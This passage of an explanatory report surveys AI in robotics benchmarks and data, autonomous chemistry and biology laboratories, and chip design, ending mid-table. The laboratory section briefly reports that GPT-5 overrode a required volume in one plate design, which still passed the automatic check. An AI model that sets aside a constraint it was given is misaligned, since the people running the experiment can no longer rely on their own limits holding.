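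Xiao and colleagues collected demonstrations for 21 scenes in which every model had failed every attempt, and for variations on those scenes. After training on these demonstrations, π0.5 improved by 72.4 percentage points on six other scenes where every model had also failed every attempt. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few scenes, but it suggests that many of the failures came from gaps in the training data rather than a fixed limit of the model.

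### Tests on real robots

A simulator can repeat exactly the same scene for every model, but this is difficult with real robots because people have to reset the objects by hand and the lighting changes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models in pairs. An evaluator sets up a scene of their choice, writes an instruction and runs two models one after the other from the same starting position, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each model's progress from 0 to 100 and chooses the better one. People at seven universities made 612 comparisons of seven models, all on the same type of robot arm.

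A ranking can be computed from these choices by giving each model a strength θ, such that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A model with a lead of 1 should win about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to account for task difficulty. To check the method, they ran every model on every task, 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from paired comparisons was closer to these full results than a ranking from conventional tests at one site was.

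Such a ranking shows only relative strength, so the top model may still fail most of its tasks. The number of comparisons also matters. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered for RoboArena but often didn't finish their evaluations, and the leaderboard now marks models with few results.

The benchmark in Chen's *RoboDojo* (2026) includes 18 real tasks on three types of two-armed robot, as well as simulated tasks. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) analyses the benchmark's published videos for the models on its leaderboard on 3 July 2026. π0.5 completed 17.1% of its attempts at the real tasks, and the next best model, InternVLA-A1, completed 4.7%. These percentages are consistent with about 170 attempts per model. AI estimates of progress from the videos suggest that π0.5 often started well but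 failed before the end. They put it at least halfway through the task in 61% of attempts, and at least three quarters of the way through in 39%.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 paired comparisons, more than nine times as many as the original RoboArena study, at 124 sites. Paid operators ran tests in homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories in September and October 2026. None of the systems completed unfamiliar tasks reliably. Three general-purpose AI agents did about as well as the five specialised robot models, which is surprising because the specialised models use so much robot data. Since no system was reliable, the similar results may be due as much to weak robot models as to capable agents.

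In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues first trained each robot model on 100 demonstrations of every task. GR00T N1.7 was best on a cheap single arm, while π0.5 was best on a research arm and a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, none of the models completed any of the five tasks, and average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Rankings differed considerably between robots, and a model's performance before this training was a poor predictor of its performance afterwards. A company choosing a model would therefore have to test it on its own robot and tasks.

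π0.5's best-known results come from Physical Intelligence, the company that built it. In 2025 its researchers tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data, with chores such as putting dishes in a sink. They mainly scored the share of each chore that the robot finished, so their numbers can't be compared directly with RoboDojo's success rates. The robot had learned from similar chores in about 100 other homes.

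The company makes the broader claim that π0.7 can combine skills in ways its training data never showed, as in its laundry test. Most models lacked this ability in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, but neither those tests nor the RoboDojo results above included π0.7. The claim rests on Physical Intelligence's own experiments until other groups test the model on tasks they choose.

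### Is there enough robot data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable body of training data. Goldberg thinks that videos of people don't fill this gap, because it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat images. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they can collect data while they work. His examples are Waymo's cars and the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he helped to found.

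Robot datasets have grown quickly since π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings in 2024. Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours from 20 types of robot for LingBot-VLA 2.0. They removed recordings with jerky movements, long periods of stillness or video that didn't match the robot's reported position, and kept 50,000 hours. That is 5.7 years of continuous operation, and Goldberg's figure is about 17,500 times larger. If datasets kept growing fivefold every two years, they would reach it in about 12 years.

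Robots may not need to catch up on data, though, because an hour of reading and an hour of movement don't contain the same amount of useful information, and most robot models already start with knowledge from the web. It matters more whether extra data still improves them. Kadam and Parsa report that the first LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

The variety of a robot's training data seems to matter more than the number of hours. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues measured how well robots handled new objects in new places. Performance roughly followed a power law in the number of training places and objects, so each doubling removed a similar share of the remaining errors. More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. With enough variety, robots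 succeeded about 90% of the time in new places, but only on narrow tasks such as pouring water. Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern when it varied the number of homes used to train its π0.5 model. With about 100 homes, the robot did roughly as well in the test homes as a version trained in those homes.

Video of people is a cheaper source of varied training data. GR00T N1.7 learned from 20,000 hours of first-person video, according to Kadam and Parsa. Wu and colleagues started with a similar amount and kept about 10,000 hours. Where a video had no record of the hand's movements, their software estimated how the camera moved and where the hand was in each frame, then combined the two to get the hand's path through the room. They discarded clips in which the estimated path jumped suddenly or would have been impossible for a human body. This partly answers Goldberg's doubts about video,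 though the paths are estimates and about half of the video was unusable.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots can't learn to use their hands well from data that leaves out touch. Even a perfect record of a hand's path wouldn't show how hard the hand was pressing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and Brooks cites an experiment by Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Speech and image recognition could build on decades of work on recording sound and pictures, but no comparable body of work exists for touch.

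The data behind LingBot-VLA 2.0 supports Brooks's description. Wu and colleagues store each moment as 55 numbers, which cover the positions of the arms, hands, waist and head and the movement of the base. Four of the numbers are held in reserve, and none record touch or force. Robots may not need touch for every delicate task, however. Black and colleagues' robot struck a match, and models of its kind typically receive no touch data. Other developers have begun to add such data. ForceVLA uses force measurements, and MoDE-VLA uses both force and touch. To test Brooks's argument fairly, researchers would train the same model with and without touch data and compare how the two versions handle objects that slip, bend or break.

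### Robots at work

Robots that already do a job can produce the kind of data that Goldberg wants. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains a robot model on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from human experts. A second network estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and the robot model learns to prefer the better ones. RECAP's developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

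Companies publish much less about robots' paid work than about demonstrations. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, gave one of the more detailed accounts in November 2025, after its robots had loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina. According to the company, they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into about 30,000 cars. Figure's targets were to place all three parts of a set correctly more than 99% of the time and to need no human intervention during a shift.

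These are the company's own figures, and the 99% is a target rather than a measured result. Even at that rate, about 300 of 30,000 sets would go wrong, and a person might have to stop the line or reset the robot each time. Judging whether such a robot saves work therefore requires the number of interventions per shift as well as the success rate. The robot also handled the same kinds of parts at the same station every day, so doing this job well doesn't show that it could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

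## Can language models plan chemistry and run a laboratory?

Laboratory machines accept written commands, but somebody still has to decide which chemicals to mix and interpret the result. Language models can help with both, partly because chemists already write molecules as text.

### Molecules as strings

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, and atoms that stand next to each other are bonded. An equals sign marks a double bond, brackets enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. The notation usually omits hydrogen atoms, because the rules of bonding determine where they go. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO: two carbons and an oxygen. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is CC(=O)O. The two react to give ethyl acetate, a common solvent, and water:

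$$\text{CCO}+\text{CC(=O)O}\rightarrow\text{CCOC(C)=O}+\text{O}$$

The ethanol's CCO is still visible at the start of the product, now joined to the two carbons of the acid.

*Molecular Transformer* (Schwaller, Laino and colleagues, 2018) treated predicting the product of a reaction as a translation problem. The model receives the starting molecules as one string, such as CCO.CC(=O)O, and writes the product's string one token at a time. It has only 12 million parameters and no hand-written rules of chemistry. The researchers trained it for 48 hours on one graphics card, using about 409,000 reactions from patents, and held back another 40,000 for testing. A molecule can have several correct strings (ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC), so they added a second copy of every training reaction, written with alternative strings. In a 24-hour training run, this raised accuracy from 88.8% to 89.6%.

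The final accuracies, in per cent, depended on the data and on how much help the model received:

| Patent reactions | Input | First answer correct | Correct answer among first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without 3D structure | Reagents marked | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Without 3D structure | Reagents not marked | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| With 3D structure | Reagents marked | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| With 3D structure | Reagents not marked | 76.2 | 85.8 |

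Reagents here are substances, such as solvents and catalysts, that take part in a reaction but contribute no atoms to the product. Marking them gives the model a hint, because you have to know the product to be sure which molecules contribute atoms. The rows without marks are therefore the fairer test. The lower two rows also require the model to distinguish molecules that differ only in their arrangement in space, like a left and a right hand. That probably accounts for much of the 12-point drop, though this dataset was also less carefully filtered.

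These results are good evidence that the architecture transfers to chemistry. On the first test, an older recurrent network scored 80.3% and the best method based on molecular graphs scored 85.6%. The recurrent network used a cruder representation of the reagents, so its architecture may not fully explain its lower score. The results don't show whether knowledge from ordinary text helps, because the model learned only from reactions.

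An accuracy of 90% is less impressive for a long synthesis. Schwaller and colleagues mention a famous route to the antibiotic tetracycline that takes 18 steps. If each prediction were right 90.4% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.904¹⁸, or about 16%. It therefore helps to know which predictions are doubtful. The model's confidence score is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. A randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 89% of the time. A chemist can use the score to try the riskiest steps before spending money on the rest.

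Later tests showed that the accuracy figures were too optimistic for unfamiliar chemistry. In 2021 Dávid Kovács and colleagues, including one of the model's original developers, found that many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training data. They also found that the model sometimes predicted the right product for the wrong reason. In 2025 John Bradshaw, Connor Coley and colleagues tested a similar model and found that it did worse on reactions from patents or authors missing from its training data than on a random sample. Robot models' scores on the LIBERO benchmark are also too optimistic for unfamiliar tasks.

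### The self-driving laboratory loop

A self-driving laboratory chooses an experiment, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. This doesn't require a language model. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces the idea to a system called Adam, whose design dates from 2004. Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots. Its successor Eve, from 2015, used statistics and machine learning to pick promising drug candidates instead of testing every compound.

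Such systems can only work on problems that their developers have described to them in a suitable form. A language model can start from a request in ordinary words and write code for instruments that it knows only from their manuals. Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that sells laboratory automation, describes the goal in *What is an autonomous lab?* as a laboratory that people can program with a scientific question rather than with individual pipette movements. A typical loop has six steps:

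1. The model searches papers, websites and a list of available chemicals for procedures that fit the goal.
2. It writes a plan in words, with the substances to combine and the measurements to take.
3. It looks up the instruments' documentation and turns the plan into code.
4. The machines carry out the code, ideally after another program has checked it.
5. The measurements return to the model as text or as a data file.
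6. The model compares them with the goal, then revises the plan or stops.

Coscientist, from *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known early example. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as a planner that could search the web, run code, look up documentation and start an experiment. According to *AutoLabs* (2026), which presents a later system of this kind, Coscientist could send commands both to machines that dispense liquids and to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

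In one test, Coscientist had to find out which wells of a plate contained red, yellow and blue liquid. It wrote code to take samples and requested a measurement of the light they absorbed. When it received the data file, it wrote more code to work out the colours from the absorbed wavelengths. The researchers had to prompt it to take into account how colours absorb light.

Coscientist also planned and ran two standard reactions for joining carbon atoms, and measurements detected the expected products. When it used a wrong command for the module that heats and shakes the samples, it looked up the documentation and corrected its code. A person moved the plates between instruments. Chemists knew both reactions well, so this tested whether a language model could find and carry out an established procedure rather than discover a new one.

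Another early system, ChemCrow, relied more on specialised software. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, note that language models struggle with chemistry problems on their own. They gave GPT-4 access to 18 expert-designed tools, so the model could use a tool to predict a reaction instead of predicting it itself. The system planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. It is hard to say which of these designs works best, because developers still mostly test their systems on tasks of their own choice. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, list the need for standard benchmarks among the field's main problems.

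### GPT-5 and 36,000 recipes for a protein

The largest of these experiments connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues wanted to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the extracted contents of bacteria, called lysate, instead of living cells. The mixture also contains DNA that encodes the protein, and many cheaper ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure its brightness to determine how much was produced.

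OpenAI points out that robots in an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, so the price of the ingredients begins to limit the research.

GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. Each plate had 384 small wells, with room for 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus samples for calibration and comparison. A program checked that the design used available ingredients, permitted volumes and the right layout. Ginkgo's software then converted it into instructions for the machines. After the reactions had run, the measurements went back to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry about them and designed more plates. Between rounds, the researchers changed what GPT-5 had to work with:

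| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | The researchers began adding ingredients that it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | It received internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and a paper with the best published recipe; people improved the lysate and DNA |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same conditions as round 3 |
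| 5 | 128 | The researchers selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

These rounds covered 29,527 mixtures. Including other plates, the project tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives the duration as two months, which fits only rounds 3 to 5.

The goal was a lower cost per gram of protein, which depends on two things:

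$$\text{cost per gram}=\frac{\text{cost of a litre of mixture}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}}$$

The baseline was a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. It cost $1,676 a litre and produced about 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 a gram. The best new mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre at $422 a gram, which implies a cost of about $1,283 a litre. It was 23% cheaper per litre and made 27% more protein, reducing the cost per gram by 40%. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

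It is less clear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline's cost, and GPT-5 did not choose their amounts. Ginkgo's standard procedure set them, using about a sixth less lysate and two fifths less DNA than the baseline. The cost of the other ingredients, which GPT-5 could vary, fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, or from about $144 to $79 per litre if those figures apply to the best mixture. That accounts for only $65 of the roughly $390 saved on each litre, and the rest came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5's choices may still have mattered a good deal, because using less lysate saves money only if the mixture keeps producing enough protein.

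The higher yield has several possible causes too. Smith and colleagues took the baseline from the published report and did not run the Stanford recipe with their own lysate, so some of the additional protein may come from better lysate rather than a better recipe. Performance also jumped in round 3, when people improved the lysate and DNA at the same time as GPT-5 received new software, more data and the Stanford paper. Smith and colleagues report no test of a conventional optimisation program with the same robots and number of attempts. With tens of thousands of mixtures, such a program might also have found a good recipe.

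GPT-5's early suggestions are better evidence that it contributed something. Before it received the Stanford paper, it had proposed several of the ingredients critical to that paper's savings. It may have drawn on similar ideas in older publications, but finding and applying such ideas is a useful part of research. The best mixtures contained several of the more than 20 new ingredients it suggested.

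People also made the headline measurement, when Smith and colleagues retested promising mixtures by hand in the same type of small tube that the Stanford team had used. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Another mixture cost slightly more, at $430 a gram, and made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though that result varied widely between replicates. A recipe that works for one protein may not suit others. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a different test detected nine.

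Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume to make room for other ingredients, and the total was too large for the procedure. In the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells contained two sugars and none of the other ingredients that GPT-5 was supposed to add. Both designs had passed the automatic check. The error rate before checking was higher, and the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed to allow for failures.

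The study had not been peer reviewed by June 2026, according to WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Two of Ginkgo's founders also stressed that people must still provide the right questions and constraints.

### AutoDNA and a week-long experiment

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument procedures so that GPT-5 could focus on the recipes. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves much of the procedure writing to language models. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. According to a Chinese news report, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), *Nature* published the research on 4 November 2026.

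AutoDNA divides the work among six agents. Four plan: one designs the procedure, one searches the literature, one tracks the chemicals in stock, and one suggests reasons for disappointing results. A fifth writes code for the instruments. The sixth schedules and runs the code, checks the results and reports back.

Before the agents use an instrument, the code-writing agent reduces its full manual to a short list of operations, each with a description and a matching command. A heating device, for example, has one command that sets the temperature and one that starts the run. With these lists, the agent wrote working code for a test that detects a genetic sequence, whereas without them it wrote only generic pseudocode that no machine could execute. The code closed the lids before heating the tubes, although nobody had asked for this. The agent also corrected its first draft, which would have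 heated and measured empty wells, by adding the missing transfer. For all eight samples, the automated test gave the same positive or negative result as a test done by hand.

The agents also improved a method for making DNA, which adds one letter at a time to a growing strand. Over several rounds, the share of strands that gained the correct letter at each step rose from 93% to 98%. Because errors compound, a 93% success rate leaves 56% (0.93⁸) of eight-letter strands complete, whereas 98% leaves 85%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, saw the yield drop slightly, and stopped. Wu and colleagues call the result comparable to one that human researchers had reached by hand.

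When several users need the same equipment, the agents can rearrange the work. In one test, an experiment needed a heater that another experiment was using, so the code-writing agent rewrote its program to use a different instrument that could hold the required temperature. Three experiments finished in 304 minutes, compared with 473 when they had to wait for one another.

The longest demonstration stored a 46-byte quotation in DNA and read it back correctly. The agents worked out how to encode the text as 78 short strands, which the laboratory then made, stored and sequenced. In the 2025 version, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments. 江 reports that the final version took 11,382 hardware operations. At three and a half hours per byte, this is not yet a practical way to store data, but it tests whether the equipment can work together for a week.

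Coordinating a run of 9,365 steps is impressive. If steps failed independently and any failure ruined the experiment, an even chance of success would require a failure rate of about 1 in 13,500 per step. The language models probably don't have to be that reliable, because they write the program and ordinary software can then repeat the same operations many times. We also can't tell from one successful run how often such runs fail.

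Wu and colleagues say that people did nothing during the storage run except refill the chemicals. That doesn't include the work before and after it. People also did a good deal in the GPT-5 study:

| Kind of work | What people did with GPT-5 | What people did with AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Wrote the instrument procedures and the rules for valid designs | Built and connected the equipment; saved the DNA-making method from earlier experiments for reuse |
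| Supplies | Prepared and loaded materials; bought new ingredients; improved the lysate and DNA | Refilled the chemicals |
| Fixing problems | Changed solutions that the machines dispensed unevenly; tightened the automatic check | Reported no repairs during the run; still have to stop magnetic beads from clumping |
| Interpretation | Guided GPT-5's summary of the findings and checked its calculations | Set the threshold for a positive test; suggested clumping as the main cause of errors in the DNA |

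In round 0, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results. GPT-5 flagged this problem in its notebook, but people had to find the cause and fix it. Ginkgo's staff tested GPT-5's solutions by hand and changed those that formed solid particles or were hard to dispense accurately.

### Making a material and knowing what it is

Success was easy to recognise in both projects. One could be judged by whether a green protein glowed, and the other by whether the text recovered from DNA matched the original. Success is harder to recognise in much of chemistry because it first requires identifying what was made.

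The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes inorganic solids. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Computer calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products by X-ray diffraction. When a first recipe failed, the system could try another.

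X-ray diffraction directs X-rays at a sample and records the angles at which they scatter. The resulting pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged, but two different arrangements can produce very similar patterns. Suppose a crystal contains equal amounts of two metals. The metals alternate in a regular order in the predicted material, but occupy the same positions at random in a material that chemists already know. The main peaks may be almost identical, and only a few weak extra peaks would reveal the regular order. If the program considers only ordered structures, it may report a new material when the robots have made the known one.

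In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London published a critique of the A-Lab's results. They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, and argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of random arrangement. They blamed the original predictions, which had ignored disorder, and the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns, which they considered unreliable.

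Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but he defended the paper as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the paper later received a correction.

The dispute was mainly about what the powders were, not whether the robots could mix and heat them. The developers originally counted a new material in 71% of the A-Lab's attempts, while critics counted none in the same experiments. If the software records a known compound as a successful new one, it may use that recipe to guide later experiments, and a faster laboratory will repeat the error more often.

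Specialists can reduce this risk by examining some of the products with a second method before anyone announces a discovery. Researchers did something similar for Adam, confirming its conclusions about yeast with manual experiments. The A-Lab produced 41 claimed successes in 17 days, few enough for a crystallographer to check every one. A laboratory that tests 36,000 mixtures would need a reliable automatic measurement for most of them, with people checking only a sample and the most important results.

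## Can language models design working chips?

Language models can write the code for a small processor, and agents built on them can run the programs that turn such code into a layout. Finding out whether the result would work as a physical chip is harder. A laboratory can try another recipe the day after a bad one, but an error in a finished chip can cost tens of millions of dollars and cause months of delay. Chip designers therefore spend much of their time checking designs before manufacturing.

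### From a specification to a factory

Large chips contain billions of transistors, and nobody places them one by one. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and a series of programs translates the description into shapes on silicon:

1. Architects write a specification, which states what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use.
2. Engineers turn the specification into RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes what the circuit does on each tick of its clock.
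3. Verification engineers write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulation of the circuit and compare its outputs with the correct ones.
4. A synthesis program converts the RTL into a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
5. A place-and-route program gives each gate a position and draws the wires.
6. Another program checks the timing. If a signal would arrive after the next clock tick, the engineers adjust the layout or go back and change the RTL.
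7. At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to a factory, usually as a file in a format called GDSII. The factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to produce the chips.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, and that verification often accounts for more than half of the spending. They work for Verkor, which sells automated chip design, so they have an interest in making the usual process look expensive.

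Most RTL is written in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. This module counts from 0 to 15 and then starts again:

```verilog
module counter (input clk, input reset, input enable,
                output reg [3:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)       count <= 0;
    else if (enable) count <= count + 1;
endmodule
```

The line with "posedge clk" means the circuit acts each time the clock signal rises. The circuit sets the count to 0 if the reset signal is on, and otherwise adds 1 if counting is enabled. The count has four bits, so it returns to 0 after 15.

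Verilog looks like ordinary software but doesn't behave like it. Suppose register a holds 3 and register b holds 5, and the circuit contains these lines:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  a <= b;
  b <= a;
end
```

In most programming languages, similar lines run one after the other and leave both variables at 5. In a circuit, both registers update at the same moment using the old values, so a becomes 5 and b becomes 3. A model trained on far more Python than Verilog can easily get this wrong.

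### Why code comes more easily than layout

Language models are well suited to the steps up to verified RTL because the specification, the code and the tests are all text. A simulator can also run a small design in seconds and show which output is wrong.

For layout, the program has to find positions for thousands or millions of gates so that the wires stay short and don't crowd one another, and a small change can affect distant parts of the chip. Evaluating a large layout can take hours or days. Training examples are also scarce, because companies keep their layouts secret and factories share the rules of their newest processes only with customers.

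Today's agents therefore usually choose settings for a place-and-route program instead of drawing layouts themselves. They run the program, read its timing report, and change the settings or the RTL. As with laboratory agents, their results are evidence of how well they operate existing tools, but little evidence of whether a transformer can learn layout geometry.

The best-known neural network for chip layout doesn't use language. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in *Nature* in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip. It represents the circuit as a graph, with components as points and connections as lines between them. A network places the large blocks, such as memories, one at a time. Once all are placed, the program calculates a reward from the estimated wire length and crowding, and the network learns from it by reinforcement learning. The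 researchers reported that the method matched or beat human experts in under six hours, and Google used it for its own AI chips.

Other specialists doubted that Google's method was better than older ones. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and reported in 2023 that commercial software often did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group hadn't pretrained the network on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, argued that the original paper lacked the data and comparisons needed to support its claims. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024.

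Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its layouts are good enough for production, but it doesn't show whether commercial software would have done as well. AlphaChip learned from circuits and rewards, so it isn't evidence that knowledge from text transfers to chip design.

### Choosing the correct attempt

A language model that writes the same module ten times will usually produce ten different versions. Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k versions is correct. If the model has written n versions and c of them are correct, then

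$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong versions. Suppose 3 of 10 versions are correct. A version picked at random is wrong 7 times out of 10, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. Of the 252 ways to pick five versions, 21 contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which version is correct. An engineer who generates five versions and picks one at random still has a 30% chance of getting a correct one. Tests can help if they reject wrong versions. Suppose all three correct versions pass the tests, and so do two of the seven wrong ones. A version picked at random from the five that pass has a 60% chance of being correct.

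Language models can do much better at writing chip code when they test it in a simulator. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone solved about 72% of VerilogEval, a set of 156 short exercises from researchers at NVIDIA. A system called MAGE, which had the same model write several versions, simulate them and repair the failures, solved 95.7%. Larger tasks were much harder. In 2025, NVIDIA's researchers released CVDP, a benchmark of 783 more realistic problems, and none of the models they tested solved more than 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. Those models are now old, and current ones probably do considerably better. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can write the tests, an important part of real work, because benchmarks supply them.

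### A processor in twelve hours

Design Conductor, Verkor's agent, is a harness around commercial language models that lets them run commands, edit files and start other copies of the model for smaller jobs. It has to build its own tests. In December 2025, Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word specification for a processor, which they named VerCore. The processor had to use RISC-V, an open standard for basic processor instructions, and have a five-stage pipeline. Its target speed was 1.6 gigahertz, and it had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction.

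Besides those 219 words, the agent received the RISC-V manuals, software for compiling test programs, and Spike, a simulator that calculates what any correct RISC-V processor should do. It first wrote and reviewed a design proposal. It then wrote the modules one at a time, with a testbench for each, before joining them and checking the whole processor against Spike.

This comparison helped the agent find an error in how VerCore handled jumps. A processor with a pipeline fetches new instructions before it has finished the earlier ones. In one test program, the instruction at address 2008 was a jump to address 2020 (both in hexadecimal), so the processor should have discarded the instruction it had already fetched from 200c. VerCore carried it out anyway. The third value written in Spike was 3224, to register 2, but VerCore wrote 300c to register 5. The agent turned the recording of the circuit's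 signals into a table, traced the wrong value to the logic for discarding instructions, and proposed a repair.

Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. It designed a faster multiplier and built several versions of the pipeline, each with a complete layout. After about 12 hours, the best version had an estimated clock rate of 1.48 gigahertz and a score of 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test of processor speed. Krishna and colleagues compare this with an old low-power Intel Celeron, which ran at 1.2 gigahertz. VerCore missed its 1.6-gigahertz target, though Verkor had ended the run at a set token limit.

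Verkor overstates the result when it describes the layout as ready for tape-out. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* points out that nobody had manufactured VerCore and its layout follows the rules of ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. No factory makes chips with that process, so engineers would have to redo the layout for a real one. The reported area also leaves out the caches, the small, fast memories that a processor needs to run at full speed. The paper's results don't include a test with Linux, although its title calls the processor "Linux-capable".

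In July 2026, Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that a version of VerCore was fully operational on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. This is useful because it means the logic works in physical hardware. It doesn't test the ASAP7 layout or the estimated clock rate, since an FPGA has its own layout and usually runs much slower. The companies didn't mention a manufactured VerCore or tests by an outside group.

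Krishna and colleagues believe that Design Conductor was the first autonomous agent to take a complete processor from specification to layout. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes an earlier processor that a program generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a person writing its logic. It ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s. Also in 2023, researchers at New York University had GPT-4 write the code for a simple 8-bit processor, with an engineer guiding the conversation, and sent the design to be manufactured. Design Conductor needed much less guidance and designed a faster processor, but that processor exists only as a design.

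### What the agent did badly

Krishna and colleagues report that the agent often made poor choices about the processor's overall structure and noticed only when the timing report came back. In one case, when the circuit was too slow, it tried to add stages to the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause.

It also sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary sequential code. At one point it assumed that a circuit would be faster if fewer lines of code depended on one another. A circuit's speed actually depends on how many gates a signal passes through between clock ticks, and a single line can describe a long chain of them. It eventually corrected such mistakes using the timing reports, but this took extra computing.

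The specification had to be precise and measurable. When Krishna and colleagues left out the limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor that still gave the right answers. With the limit in place, the agent added a counter to its testbench and checked that the processor met the target. An experienced engineer might have checked this without being told. Krishna and colleagues conclude that skilled architects still need to guide the system. Tångring, in *Vibekoodattu RISC-V*, reports that the system's developers expect a design like VerCore to need substantial manual work before production.

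### Larger designs and an objection about training data

Some people in the industry objected that the language models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors during training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) dismiss this as "a specious point" in *Design Conductor 2.0*, but it matters for what VerCore shows, because combining remembered designs into a working processor, though useful, is easier than designing a circuit nobody has built before.

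Their second paper offers a better test. Verkor rebuilt the harness, switched to models released in April 2026, and had the agent design four circuits:

| Circuit | Cost relative to VerCore | Approximate run time | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for adding and subtracting decimal numbers | 2.1 times | 9 hours | 918,000 sets of inputs |
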